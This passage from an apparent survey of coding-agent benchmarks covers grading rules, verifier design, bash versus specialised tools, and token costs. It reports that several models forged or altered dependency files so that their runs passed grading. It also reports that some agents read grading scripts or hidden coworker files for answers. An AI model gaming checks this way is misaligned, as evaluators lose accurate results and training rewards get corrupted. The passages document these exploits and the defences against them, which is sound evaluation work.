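The two studies' findings are more similar than they look. Arjmandi's tasks were harder for the systems he tested. Of all his graded runs, 48 percent passed, as did 27 percent of those that reached the time limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9 percent of V2 overall and 83 percent at the limit. In both studies, cancelled runs passed less often than average, but too many passed to treat a timeout as evidence of wrong code.

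Other benchmarks treat a timeout as a failure. *SpecPath* (2026), which tests agents on equivalent specifications that reach them through different histories, has the same 20-minute limit as Arjmandi but counts a timeout as a failure. A task also fails if the patch is missing or does not apply. A missing response from the model's provider does not count against the agent, because it doesn't reflect the agent's work.

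The rule for grading timed-out runs can change which scaffold appears better. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents solved 50.0 percent of Arjmandi's tasks and Anthropic's own scaffold solved 48.8 percent. If timeouts had counted as failures, deepagents would have lost 11 passes and dropped to 43.1 percent, more than five points behind. Arjmandi originally planned to use that rule, and an earlier version of the paper said the study had done so, but the records showed that the grader had scored the patches from timed-out runs instead. On V2, the stricter rule would have lowered Gemini's score by about ten points, to 84.7 percent.

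Arjmandi treats correct output and completion without help as separate outcomes, which seems right. A developer who reviews every patch may not care whether the agent stopped by itself, but in an unattended system, failure to stop is a fault even if the code is good. A benchmark can report both outcomes by giving the pass rate and the number of passes that came from cancelled runs.

Reruns further complicate the comparison. When Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds on V2, they reran any attempt that reached the limit without passing. They did this once, with fewer runs in parallel, and counted the second result. They applied this rule to every combination of model and scaffold, but it still gives slow systems a second chance that they wouldn't get under single-attempt scoring.

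### Grading in the agent's own container

The simplest way to grade a run is to start the verifier in the container the agent just used. Everything is already in place, so there is no patch to transfer. The original SWE-Bench Pro did this. Its verifier restored the test files first but left the rest of the container unchanged, including the programs that the tests depended on.

That gap allowed false passes. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that altered only a program outside the project, and the old verifier gave it full credit. Real agents also benefited from changes outside the patch. When a closed network kept them from downloading a dependency, some built a fake version of it in the container. Gemini fabricated or altered dependency files in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, also forged a dependency. All of these attempts passed in the agent's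 own container.

Three tasks are worth about 0.5 points on V2, much less than the 12 points between the strongest and weakest systems but more than the 0.3 points between the top two.

Grading in the agent's container can also fail correct work. In the comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues graded each run only once, in that container. Two of the scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, gave the agent a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) than the verifier used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the verifier then crashed, so the trials counted as failures. Five of them involved Kimi K3 under Pi, where they could account for up to 0.8 points. No trial under mini-SWE-agent failed this way.

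### Grading the patch in a fresh container

For V2's main results, the scaffold stages all the changes in the working directory and saves the diff. It then applies this patch to a new container made from the task's original image and runs the same verifier there. The forged dependencies failed at this stage because the fake files were not in the patch.

Dan and colleagues also run the verifier in the agent's container. If the two grades differ, they grade the patch in two more fresh containers and take the majority of the three clean results. This reduces the chance that an unreliable test decides the outcome.

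Like V2, other systems grade patches in a fresh environment. Arjmandi extracts the patch from outside the agent's virtual machine and grades it in a separate container, and SpecPath runs its hidden tests in a fresh workspace. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL* describes the same approach in a system that trains models by reinforcement learning. Before running the tests, that system's grader can also reject patches that make prohibited changes. False passes would be especially harmful in training, because grades become rewards and the model would learn to repeat whatever earned them.

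An agent can add an imitation of a missing library to the repository and direct the project to use it. The patch carries both changes into the fresh container, so grading there does not expose the forgery. Dan and colleagues therefore check patches for dependencies that point to unusual locations and for large new directories that resemble an outside library. They also search the trajectories for signs that an agent wrote to the places where packages are stored. A correct fix copied from the internet also passes, unless the scaffold prevents the download.

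Honest work can also fail in the fresh container. If a fix needs a package that the agent installed by hand, the code may run in the agent's container but fail in the new one. This is arguably fair for a bug fix, since another developer who received only the patch would have the same problem. The result also depends on how the scaffold takes the diff. If Git ignores a required file, the patch will lack it even when the scaffold stages everything else.

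### Resetting the test files

Both kinds of grading need a rule for test files the agent edited. The hidden tests usually come as a separate patch, which may not apply if the agent has changed the same lines. An agent can cause this conflict without trying to influence its grade.

In one V2 task from the flipt project, the agent has to replace an old configuration setting. Every correct solution also updates a sample configuration file that the tests use, and the hidden test patch edits the same file. The original verifier reset test code but deliberately left such sample files alone, so the hidden patch failed to apply and the task counted as unsolved. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way. After the repair, no runs failed for this reason.

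The new verifier restores every file that the hidden test patch touches and removes the agent's own test files if they conflict with the hidden ones. It also restores other test data that the agent modified. Six tasks needed exceptions to this step because their reference fixes change test data, so a full reset would have undone part of the correct solution.

If the scaffold kills an ordinary Git command halfway through, Git can leave a lock file that blocks later changes to the repository, so the verifier also deletes these files.

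It also deletes Python's compiled copies of source files. Python reuses a compiled copy if the size and timestamp recorded in it match those of the source file. An agent that temporarily restores the old code with `git stash`, perhaps to confirm that a test used to fail, can leave behind a compiled copy of the old code that appears to match the new file. The verifier then tests the buggy code instead of the fix.

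After these changes, Dan and colleagues tested the reference patch and an empty patch on all 642 tasks. The reference patch passed every task and the empty patch failed every task, so an agent that submits nothing can't earn credit.

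## Specialised tools compared with a shell alone

A year before mini-SWE-agent, the same developers took almost the opposite approach with SWE-agent, which gave models specialised tools. Each tool has named arguments and does one job, such as reading, searching or editing a file. Language models handled a plain shell badly in 2024, and the developers expected them to do better with these tools. Experiments from 2026 repeat the comparison with newer models. Some still score much lower without specialised tools, while others do as well or better with bash alone, usually at lower cost.

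### SWE-agent's interface

SWE-agent adds its own commands to an ordinary Linux shell, which the agent can still use. Among them, `find_file` searches for file names, `search_file` for text in one file, and `search_dir` for text in a whole directory. Each of these three lists up to 50 matches. If there are more, it lists none and returns a suggestion to make the query more specific.

The `open` command displays a file in a viewer, 100 numbered lines at a time. The viewer also shows the file's path, its total length and the number of lines above and below the window. The agent scrolls with `scroll_up` and `scroll_down` or jumps to a line with `goto`.

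To change the open file, the agent names a range of lines and supplies the new text. The login-form fix in django-11790 might look like this:

```
edit 194:194
        self.fields['username'].max_length = self.username_field.max_length or 254
        self.fields['username'].widget.attrs['maxlength'] = self.fields['username'].max_length
end_of_edit
```

With `sed`, the quotation marks in these lines could make the command fail silently. Here the text goes into the file as written. A linter (a program that looks for errors in code without running it) checks the result before the scaffold accepts the edit. If the edit introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the scaffold discards it, shows the agent the error and the lines before and after, and prompts it to try again. After a successful edit, the viewer displays the new lines, so the agent doesn't have to request them.

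SWE-agent also shortens the history. It keeps the last five outputs in full and reduces each older one to a single line.

### What each part contributed

*SWE-agent* reports tests of the interface with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes. The model solved 18.0 percent of the tasks with the full interface and 7.3 percent with a plain shell.

That comparison slightly overstates the interface's benefit, because SWE-agent's prompt included a demonstration (a worked example of solving a task) and this shell run's prompt did not. With a demonstration, the plain shell reached 11.0 percent, which narrows the gap to 7.0 points. With no demonstration on either side, the gap is 9.0 points.

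The researchers also ran an ablation, in which they removed or changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Part | Change | Pass rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full interface | – | 18.0% | – |
| Editor | No syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Editor | No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Search | Results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
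| Viewer | 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer | Whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| History | All outputs kept in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Prompt | No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

The editor mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent did slightly worse than the plain shell with a demonstration, even though it still had its search commands and shortened history. GPT-4 Turbo had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, and it often made mistakes. Even with the editor, GPT-4 Turbo had at least one edit rejected by the syntax check in 51.7 percent of its runs on the full SWE-bench. An agent that began editing had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually making a successful edit, but after one failed edit the chance dropped to 57.2 percent.

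A specialised tool can also make an agent worse. One version of the search command showed one match at a time, like the search box in a text editor, and moved on when the agent typed `next`. Agents tended to go through every match until they ran out of money or context. They solved 12.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 15.7 percent with no search command.

The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. For example, removing the search commands lowered the score by 2.3 points, or seven tasks. The interface also had an advantage over the shell because the researchers had adjusted it after watching GPT-4 Turbo work on SWE-bench development tasks. They describe no similar effort to improve the plain shell. They tested the finished interface with Claude 3 Opus, which solved 13.0 percent of Lite, but did not test that model with a plain shell.

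### One loop with eight tools or with bash

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They wrote a scaffold with a fixed loop and swapped other parts, including the tools and the method for shortening long histories. In one setting, the agent has bash and seven specialised tools, six for reading, writing, editing, listing, finding and searching files and one for fetching web pages. In the other, bash is the agent's only way to work with the code. Both settings also include a tool for keeping a written plan.

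The researchers used four open-weight models: Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5, which has 128 billion. Each model attempted every task once in each setting, with a limit of 300 steps.

| Benchmark and model | Eight tools | Bash only | Difference (points) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0* | $0.09 → $0.03 |
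| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | $0.34 → $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6* | $2.33 → $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2* | $3.14 → $1.72 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1* | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | $2.22 → $2.75 |

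An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference under McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that only one of the two settings solved. If the tools made no difference, these tasks should split about evenly between the settings. The researchers also corrected for making many comparisons.

On SWE-bench Verified, the losses for Nemotron-3 30B and Mistral and the gain for Nemotron-3 550B are statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, only Nemotron-3 30B's loss is significant. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so Mistral's gain of 6.7 points there is a difference of six tasks and could easily be chance. Mistral's Terminal-Bench runs also cost more with bash than with the full set of tools.

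Nemotron-3 550B provides the best evidence for using a shell alone. It solved 18 more of the 500 SWE-bench tasks with only bash than with all eight tools, at less than half the cost. But strong models can still benefit from specialised tools. Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models when it had all eight tools, and its score fell the most when it had only bash.

### Why the models reacted differently

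When given only bash, Nemotron-3 30B kept calling tools it didn't have. On Terminal-Bench, 66 percent of its bash runs ended after such a call, and its average run shrank from 71 steps to 15. On SWE-bench Verified, 75.4 percent of its bash runs ended without an edit to the code, compared with 27.8 percent when it had all the tools.

The scaffold may have contributed to some of this loss. A reminder like the one mini-SWE-agent sends after a malformed reply might have kept more of these runs going.

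Mistral also stopped early. On SWE-bench Verified, 32.8 percent of its bash-only runs ended without an edit, against 1.2 percent with the full tool set. Among its failed runs, the share that never found the right file rose from 16.0 percent with the full set to 41.4 percent with bash alone. GPT-5.5 sorted the failures into stages, and its labels mostly agreed with human annotators' labels on a sample of 50. The reason these runs stopped is less clear than for Nemotron-3 30B.

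Mistral's tool use helps explain why removing every tool but bash did not hurt its performance on Terminal-Bench. When it had every tool, it used bash for 71.9 percent of its actions there, compared with only 40.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so removing the other tools changed how it worked much less on Terminal-Bench.

A model that can reliably combine several operations in one command, such as `git diff && python repro.py`, may need fewer steps with bash than with separate tools for reading, editing and running code. On SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-3 550B made 32 percent fewer tool calls with bash. The median size of its largest edit in a run grew from 18 lines to 54, and the average number of times it changed a file it had already edited fell from 4.6 to 1.5.

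SWE-agent's designers also wanted agents to do more in each step. For GPT-4 Turbo, that meant replacing clumsy sequences of shell commands with one edit command. But Nemotron-3 550B was good enough at bash to do in one step work that the specialised tools seem to have split into several.

The two middle cases fit the pattern less well. Nemotron-3 120B took more steps with bash (an average of 101 on SWE-bench Verified, up from 77), with no gain. Repeated edits also fell for Nemotron-3 30B, from 3.3 to 0.4 per task, but this does not indicate efficiency, because three quarters of its runs never edited anything.

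### Checks that come with the tools

In this experiment, switching to bash removed two checks on edits along with the specialised tools, and it also changed the agent's instructions. When an agent edits a Python file with a specialised tool, the scaffold runs a quick check and reports syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. It also refuses to change a file that the agent hasn't read or that has changed since the agent read it. The instructions differ because each setting needs its own. For example, the description of bash in the bash-only setting warns that nothing validates edits and tells the agent to read files back afterwards.

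The results therefore compare two complete interfaces, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The SWE-agent ablation suggests this matters, since the syntax check added 3.0 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score.

Still, the lack of checks on edits can't explain most of the large losses, because so many of the additional failures happened before any edit. With bash, an extra 31.6 percent of Mistral's SWE-bench runs ended without an edit. If those runs would otherwise have passed at Mistral's usual rate, they account for about 22 of the 23.2 points it lost. The same calculation for Nemotron-3 30B gives about 12 of its 15 points. These estimates are rough because the runs without edits may have been on harder tasks.

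For Nemotron-3 550B, the bias probably goes the other way. It scored higher even without the automatic checks, so bash with a syntax check might score higher still. Fan and colleagues did not test that combination. They also compared the tools in only one configuration, with planning turned on and a 128,000-token context window.

### Similar pass rates, different reliability

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, looked for effects that a pass rate can miss. They compared six designs that give an agent roughly the same abilities:

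- bash alone
- bash with four simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files
- bash with a search tool that takes questions in ordinary language
- Python code in place of shell commands
- bash with a tool for recording hypotheses
- bash with a scratchpad for notes

Three models (Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) made ten attempts at each of 65 tasks from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark meant to limit the chance that models have seen the solutions. The full experiment had 11,700 runs.

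For each model, the pass rate was about the same in all six designs. The differences appeared when the researchers asked how often an agent would solve the same task several times in a row. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, their measure is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Passᵏ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeds. Occasional failures lower it sharply. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts has a pass rate of 0.9, but its pass⁵ is 0.5 and its pass⁹ is only 0.1.

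The four simple tools raised this measure for all three models, and no other design did so.

| | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass⁹, bash alone | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| pass⁹, with four tools | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| Tool errors per run, bash alone | 3.11 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Operations per bash command | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Change in input tokens with four tools | −32% | +20% | +20% |

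Qwen's pass⁹ rose 4.7-fold from a very low base, equivalent to going from about one task in 65 that the agent solves every time to six. The gains for Kimi and Sonnet are equivalent to one or two tasks. Kimi's small gain persisted when the researchers increased the number of attempts from 10 to 30. On three other sets of coding tasks, the tools raised Qwen's pass⁵ by 8.0 to 15.6 points and Kimi's by 0 to 4.4.

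A higher pass⁹ with about the same pass rate also means that an agent's successes are less evenly spread across tasks. It solves some tasks nearly every time and others less often. A developer would probably prefer this, because it is easier to know which tasks to hand over.

Qwen probably gained from the tools because it made fewer mistakes with them. With bash alone, it broke a file while editing 1.64 times per run and wrote a malformed command 0.96 times. With the four tools, these rates fell to 0.19 and 0.01. Errors such as wrong file paths rose from 0.52 to 0.97 per run, but Xu and colleagues suspect that the tools only made existing mistakes visible. The Django example would fit this, since `sed` failed silently there, whereas an editing tool normally returns an error when it can't find the text to replace.

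Kimi and Sonnet made few of these errors even without the tools, and the tools raised their cost. Both models often combined several operations in one bash command. The tools split this work into more steps, and each extra step sends the whole conversation to the model again. Qwen rarely combined operations, so the tools added few steps, and it saved tokens by making fewer mistakes. The Nemotron-3 550B results fit this explanation well.

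### Python, search and note-taking

If combining operations saves money, a language that combines them more easily than bash should save more. In the Python design, the agent writes short programs that can loop over files, change them and run a test in one step. Average steps per run fell from 77 to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Sonnet.

The percentages are safer to rely on than the counts, because Xu and colleagues give lower averages for the bash runs elsewhere in the paper (64, 56 and 74 steps) and don't explain the difference.

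Python did not give the agents new abilities. Of 100 Python actions the researchers inspected, 97 had an equivalent in the bash design, and the other three contained broken code. Another reason Sonnet used fewer tokens with Python is that it tended to edit and test together, whereas with bash it sometimes rewrote a whole file several times before running it. But Python did not make the agents more reliable. Qwen's pass⁹ fell from 0.020 to 0.002, and the other two models did no better on that measure than with bash alone.

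The search tool changed which files agents read but had little effect on the patches they wrote. The tool was a second copy of the same model running ordinary commands such as `grep`, with no special index of the code. Agents varied their questions to it more than their `grep` patterns, and they opened more of the relevant files. Sonnet's share of relevant files read rose from 57.8 to 64.3 percent, though it also opened more irrelevant ones. The final patches were about as similar to one another as without the tool.

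The tools for hypotheses and notes made little difference. Agents mostly used the scratchpad to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway, and they seldom recorded more than one hypothesis.

### Office tasks

Neither of these two studies tested any of the strongest models of 2026. The closest comparison for stronger models is a study of mostly office work, *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany and 480 from APEX-Agents. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm with a chat service, file storage, a code host, a project tracker and coworkers played by a language model. APEX-Agents consists of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

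Unlike the coding experiments, this one included agents with no shell. Some called specialised tools directly, and others wrote programs that could use only those tools. In another design, agents had bash and a folder where they could save tools for later tasks. The table gives the average score, which includes credit for partly finished work, and the cost per task.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
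|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools only | 44.9% ($1.20) | 45.3% ($0.66) | 41.1% ($0.73) | 39.8% ($0.52) |
| Programs using those tools | 52.9% ($0.64) | 45.1% ($0.54) | 40.1% ($0.61) | 37.8% ($0.48) |
| Bash and specialised tools | 67.2% ($0.55) | 66.3% ($0.60) | 47.2% ($0.60) | 45.5% ($0.42) |
| Bash and saved tools | 67.1% ($0.35) | 66.4% ($0.61) | 46.9% ($0.50) | 45.9% ($0.44) |
| Bash alone | 69.4% ($0.37) | 67.1% ($0.56) | 48.5% ($0.48) | 44.6% ($0.40) |

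Coding scaffolds that offer specialised tools nearly always include a shell too, so the most relevant comparison is between bash alone and bash with specialised tools. Adding the tools changed the score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95 percent confidence interval −3.0 to +1.9) and by −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +1.9). A small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Adding the specialised tools to bash more than doubled Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany, from 264,000 to 569,000 tokens per task. Some of the increase may come from the definitions of the 60 tools, which the model receives with every call.

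Bash outscored specialised tools alone by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany and by 6.2 points on APEX-Agents. The larger gap is weaker evidence about interfaces than it seems, because TheAgentCompany has no standard set of tools for language models and the researchers wrote their own. Their tools cover the operations they judged relevant to the tasks, while an agent with a shell can contact any part of the services. Some of the 24.6 points may therefore come from operations the researchers left out. The gap was much smaller on APEX-Agents, which came with its own tools.

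The agents that wrote programs could combine many operations in one step, as in bash, but could reach only what the specialised tools could. On TheAgentCompany, they still scored 21.2 points below the agents that used bash, so the ability to combine operations, at least in this form, explains little of the shell's lead. About a third of their programs on that benchmark returned an error, so they may also have had trouble with an unfamiliar way of working.

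While developing the study, the researchers noticed that the shell's wider reach also let some agents take answers from the grading scripts in TheAgentCompany's public repository, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the coworker files before the runs they report, which kept these shortcuts from inflating the shell's results.

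Mak and colleagues recommend bash where a company can isolate the agent, and programs limited to approved tools where its rules require a fixed list of actions. In their tests, agents scored 7 to 22 points lower with the limited programs than with bash.

### Training on one set of tools

Fan and colleagues think that Nemotron-3 30B failed with bash because it had learned a particular set of tool calls in training and reverted to those calls even though the tools were missing. They are probably right, since the model called tools that its instructions didn't mention. Mak and colleagues make a similar assumption about frontier models, which they describe as trained to use bash.

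Other results fit this explanation better than one based on size. Qwen3Coder-30B has about as many parameters as Nemotron-3 30B, but its pass rate was nearly the same with bash as with the four simple tools. Mistral, which is more than four times as large as either, lost 23.2 points. These models ran in different scaffolds on different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Fan and colleagues also cite a comparison of complete scaffolds in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best in OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in SWE-agent.

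Neither study tested the explanation directly. A proper test would train copies of one model on different sets of tools, then run every copy with every set. If familiarity is what matters, each copy should do best with the tools it trained on. If bash is harder to use regardless of training, the copy trained on bash should still do worse with it than the other copies do with their own tools. TheAgentCompany's results don't settle the question either. Its tools were written for the study, so the models can't have trained on that exact set, but those tools also give access to less than the shell does.

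Until someone separates these causes, a shell-only leaderboard will measure a mix of programming ability and practice with bash. On SWE-bench Verified, Mistral scored 2.8 points higher than Nemotron-3 550B when both had all eight tools, but 24.0 points lower with bash alone.

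## Context limits, step limits and token cost

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole conversation again at every step. If an agent prints a file at step 5 of a 90-step run, the model receives that file 85 times. Providers charge by the token, which is about four characters of ordinary English. They charge for every repetition, usually at a discount. A long conversation can also exceed the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once.

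### The cost of resending the history

Part of every call is fixed. It consists of the preamble (the system prompt and tool definitions) and the description of the task. If the fixed part has $P$ tokens and each step adds $g$ tokens of replies and command output, then the call at step $k$ contains $P + g(k-1)$ tokens. Over a run of $n$ steps, the total input is

$$T = nP + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square. The formula fits mini-SWE-agent well because that agent's history never shrinks.

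*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured these quantities for three scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product with specialised tools. Its most detailed figures are for the model GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which annotators expected to take more than an hour.

| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hard tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
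|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble (tokens) | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
| Fixed tokens per call, $P$ | 17,134 | 1,382 | 7,579 |
| Tokens added per step, $g$ | 937 | 648 | 681 |
| Average steps per run | 88.1 | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Input per run, from the formula | 5.1 million | 2.2 million | 1.4 million |
| Input per run, measured | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |

For a run of 90 steps, the formula gives

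$$\text{Claude Code: } 90 \times 17{,}134 + 937 \times 4{,}005 \approx 5.3 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{mini-SWE-agent: } 90 \times 1{,}382 + 648 \times 4{,}005 \approx 2.7 \text{ million}$$

Claude Code's preamble is 20 times as long as mini-SWE-agent's, but it accounts for only about 1.5 million of the 5.3 million tokens, and the history makes up the rest. The history exceeds the fixed text in runs of at least 38 steps in Claude Code and at least 6 steps in mini-SWE-agent. Doubling a run from 45 to 90 steps multiplies the total input by 3.1 in Claude Code and by 3.9 in mini-SWE-agent.

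Claude Code's history grows faster mainly because it includes more of the model's own text and reasoning. Liu and Han estimate that it carries about 58,000 tokens of these per run, compared with about 1,700 in mini-SWE-agent. Command output doesn't explain the difference, since it averages about 1,100 to 1,200 characters in all three scaffolds. Liu and Han infer that Claude Code resends the reasoning, because their reconstruction of its input falls short without it. However, they put the reasoning at only 82 of the 937 tokens per step, so it is unclear how much of the 58,000 is reasoning.

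The formula underestimates the measured totals by 23 percent for Claude Code and 41 percent for mini-SWE-agent. Some of this gap is expected when the formula uses an average number of steps, because long runs use disproportionately more tokens. In Claude Code, for example, one run of 40 steps and one of 140 would average 6.5 million tokens, while two runs of 90 would average 5.3 million. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting costs.

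### How the smallest preamble can cost the most

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 45 tasks, Claude Code took an average of 104 steps and added 1,308 tokens per step, and mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added 1,037. The history terms are

$$\text{Claude Code: } 1{,}308 \times \frac{104 \times 103}{2} \approx 7.0 \text{ million}$$

$$\text{mini-SWE-agent: } 1{,}037 \times \frac{141 \times 140}{2} \approx 10.2 \text{ million}$$

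With the fixed-text sizes measured for GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sends about 8.8 million tokens in total and mini-SWE-agent about 10.4 million. mini-SWE-agent sends less at any given step, but its 37 extra steps come at the end, when the history is longest. On these figures, it would have needed to finish in about 129 steps to send no more than Claude Code.

For the same reason, shortening a run cuts its cost by a larger percentage than it cuts the number of steps. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, a tool for keeping a written plan cut Nemotron-3 550B's steps on SWE-bench Verified by 24 percent and its average input per call by 12 percent, which reduced the cost per task by 30 percent, from $3.31 to $2.33. The tool reduced the cost for Mistral-Medium-3.5 by 32 percent. Most of the steps eliminated were checks after the edit, and pass rates fell by 2.0 points for Nemotron and 0.4 points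 for Mistral.

Planning had the opposite effect on Nemotron-3 30B, which took almost four times as many steps with a plan. Its pass rate rose from 13.6 to 25.2 percent, because without a plan it often stopped before editing anything.

### Cache prices

The formula counts tokens, but not all tokens cost the same. Providers store the processed form of recent input, and when a new call begins with the same text, they charge less for the repeated text. Almost all of an agent's input qualifies for this lower price, because each call repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end.

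Liu and Han report that a cached token costs 28.7 percent of the normal input price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3.3 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If every repeated token came from the cache, Claude Code's 5.3 million tokens would cost as much as 1.6 million full-price tokens at GLM's discount, or 0.27 million at DeepSeek's. The total cost would be lower but would still grow with the square of the number of steps.

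Liu and Han repriced each model's tokens at the other vendor's rates and found that the difference in cache prices did not change how the three scaffolds ranked by cost for either model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent at one vendor's prices and 2.09 times as much at the other's. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it cost 5 percent less at one vendor's prices and 21 percent less at the other's.

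### Measured costs

The table gives Liu and Han's average cost per run at list prices, including output tokens. Where a cell has two values, the second comes from a rerun. "Other tasks" are the 447 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that remain after excluding the 45 hard ones and the eight that need a public web service for grading.

| Model and tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
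|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard (CNY) | 0.97 / 1.06 | 1.81 / 2.09 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 3.2 / 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, hard (CNY) | 4.13 / 3.20 | 2.86 / 2.42 | 2.41 / 1.63 | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard (CNY) | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard (CNY) | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, other tasks (CNY) | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard (USD) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

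The most expensive scaffold cost between 1.03 and 4.0 times as much as the cheapest, and no scaffold was the most expensive throughout. OpenCode was the cheapest for the first three models but the most expensive for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard tasks. Reruns of GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview ranked the scaffolds in the same order by cost, so the differences are probably not due to chance. Spending more did not detectably raise the pass rate with GLM-5.3-Flash, where a solved task cost 4.28 CNY in Claude Code and 1.36 CNY in OpenCode.

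Dan and colleagues also found, on SWE-Bench Pro V2, that the scaffold's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, a scaffold with specialised tools. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold they tried. Liu and Han also cite a study of terminal tasks in which tokens per solved task differed 40-fold between scaffolds. Token ratios can overstate the difference in cost, though, if most of the extra tokens come from the cache.

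Default settings also affect cost. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code a year older than the one in their main runs. The older release does not turn on extended thinking by default, so the model wrote about a quarter as much output. Each task cost 44% as much, and the model solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the main runs.

### Dropping and summarising old messages

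A scaffold can shorten the history before it fills the context window, a step often called compaction. It can drop old command outputs, as SWE-agent does, or have a model summarise older messages and continue from the summary. Dropping outputs avoids the extra model call that summarising needs, but the agent loses the details. Summarising also shortens the agent's own messages.

Fan and colleagues compared four ways of managing the history with none at all:

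- dropping old outputs and leaving a short stub in place of each
- dropping them but saving copies, which the agent can retrieve with a tool
- summarising old messages
- dropping outputs first, with saved copies, and summarising only if the history is still too long

The combined method drops outputs when the history reaches 60 percent of the usable window and summarises at 85 percent. All four methods leave the system prompt, the task and the most recent steps unchanged. The summary comes from a separate call to the model under test.

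The researchers ran four models with context windows limited to four sizes. The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged across the four methods, and the corresponding gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Window (tokens) | No management | With management | Gain (points) | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10.0% | 45.6% | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 34.3% | 50.2% | 15.9 | 7.5 |
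| 96,000 | 45.2% | 50.7% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 48.1% | 50.8% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Without context management, a run ended as soon as the conversation no longer fit in the context window. On SWE-bench Verified, this happened in 78.7 percent of runs with the smallest window and 8.7 percent with the largest. It never happened with context management. With a 32,000-token window, the unmanaged runs had a median length of only 20 to 30 steps, and most ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code. The managed runs went through similar stages of work but lasted long enough for the agent to edit and test.

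Losing old details seems to do little harm. Models with a managed history scored only about five points lower with 32,000 tokens than with four times as much. Agents hardly used the tool for retrieving dropped outputs, which also suggests that the loss did little harm. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered the tool, no agent called it. Dropping outputs with the option to retrieve them scored higher than dropping them without it in 15 comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in three.

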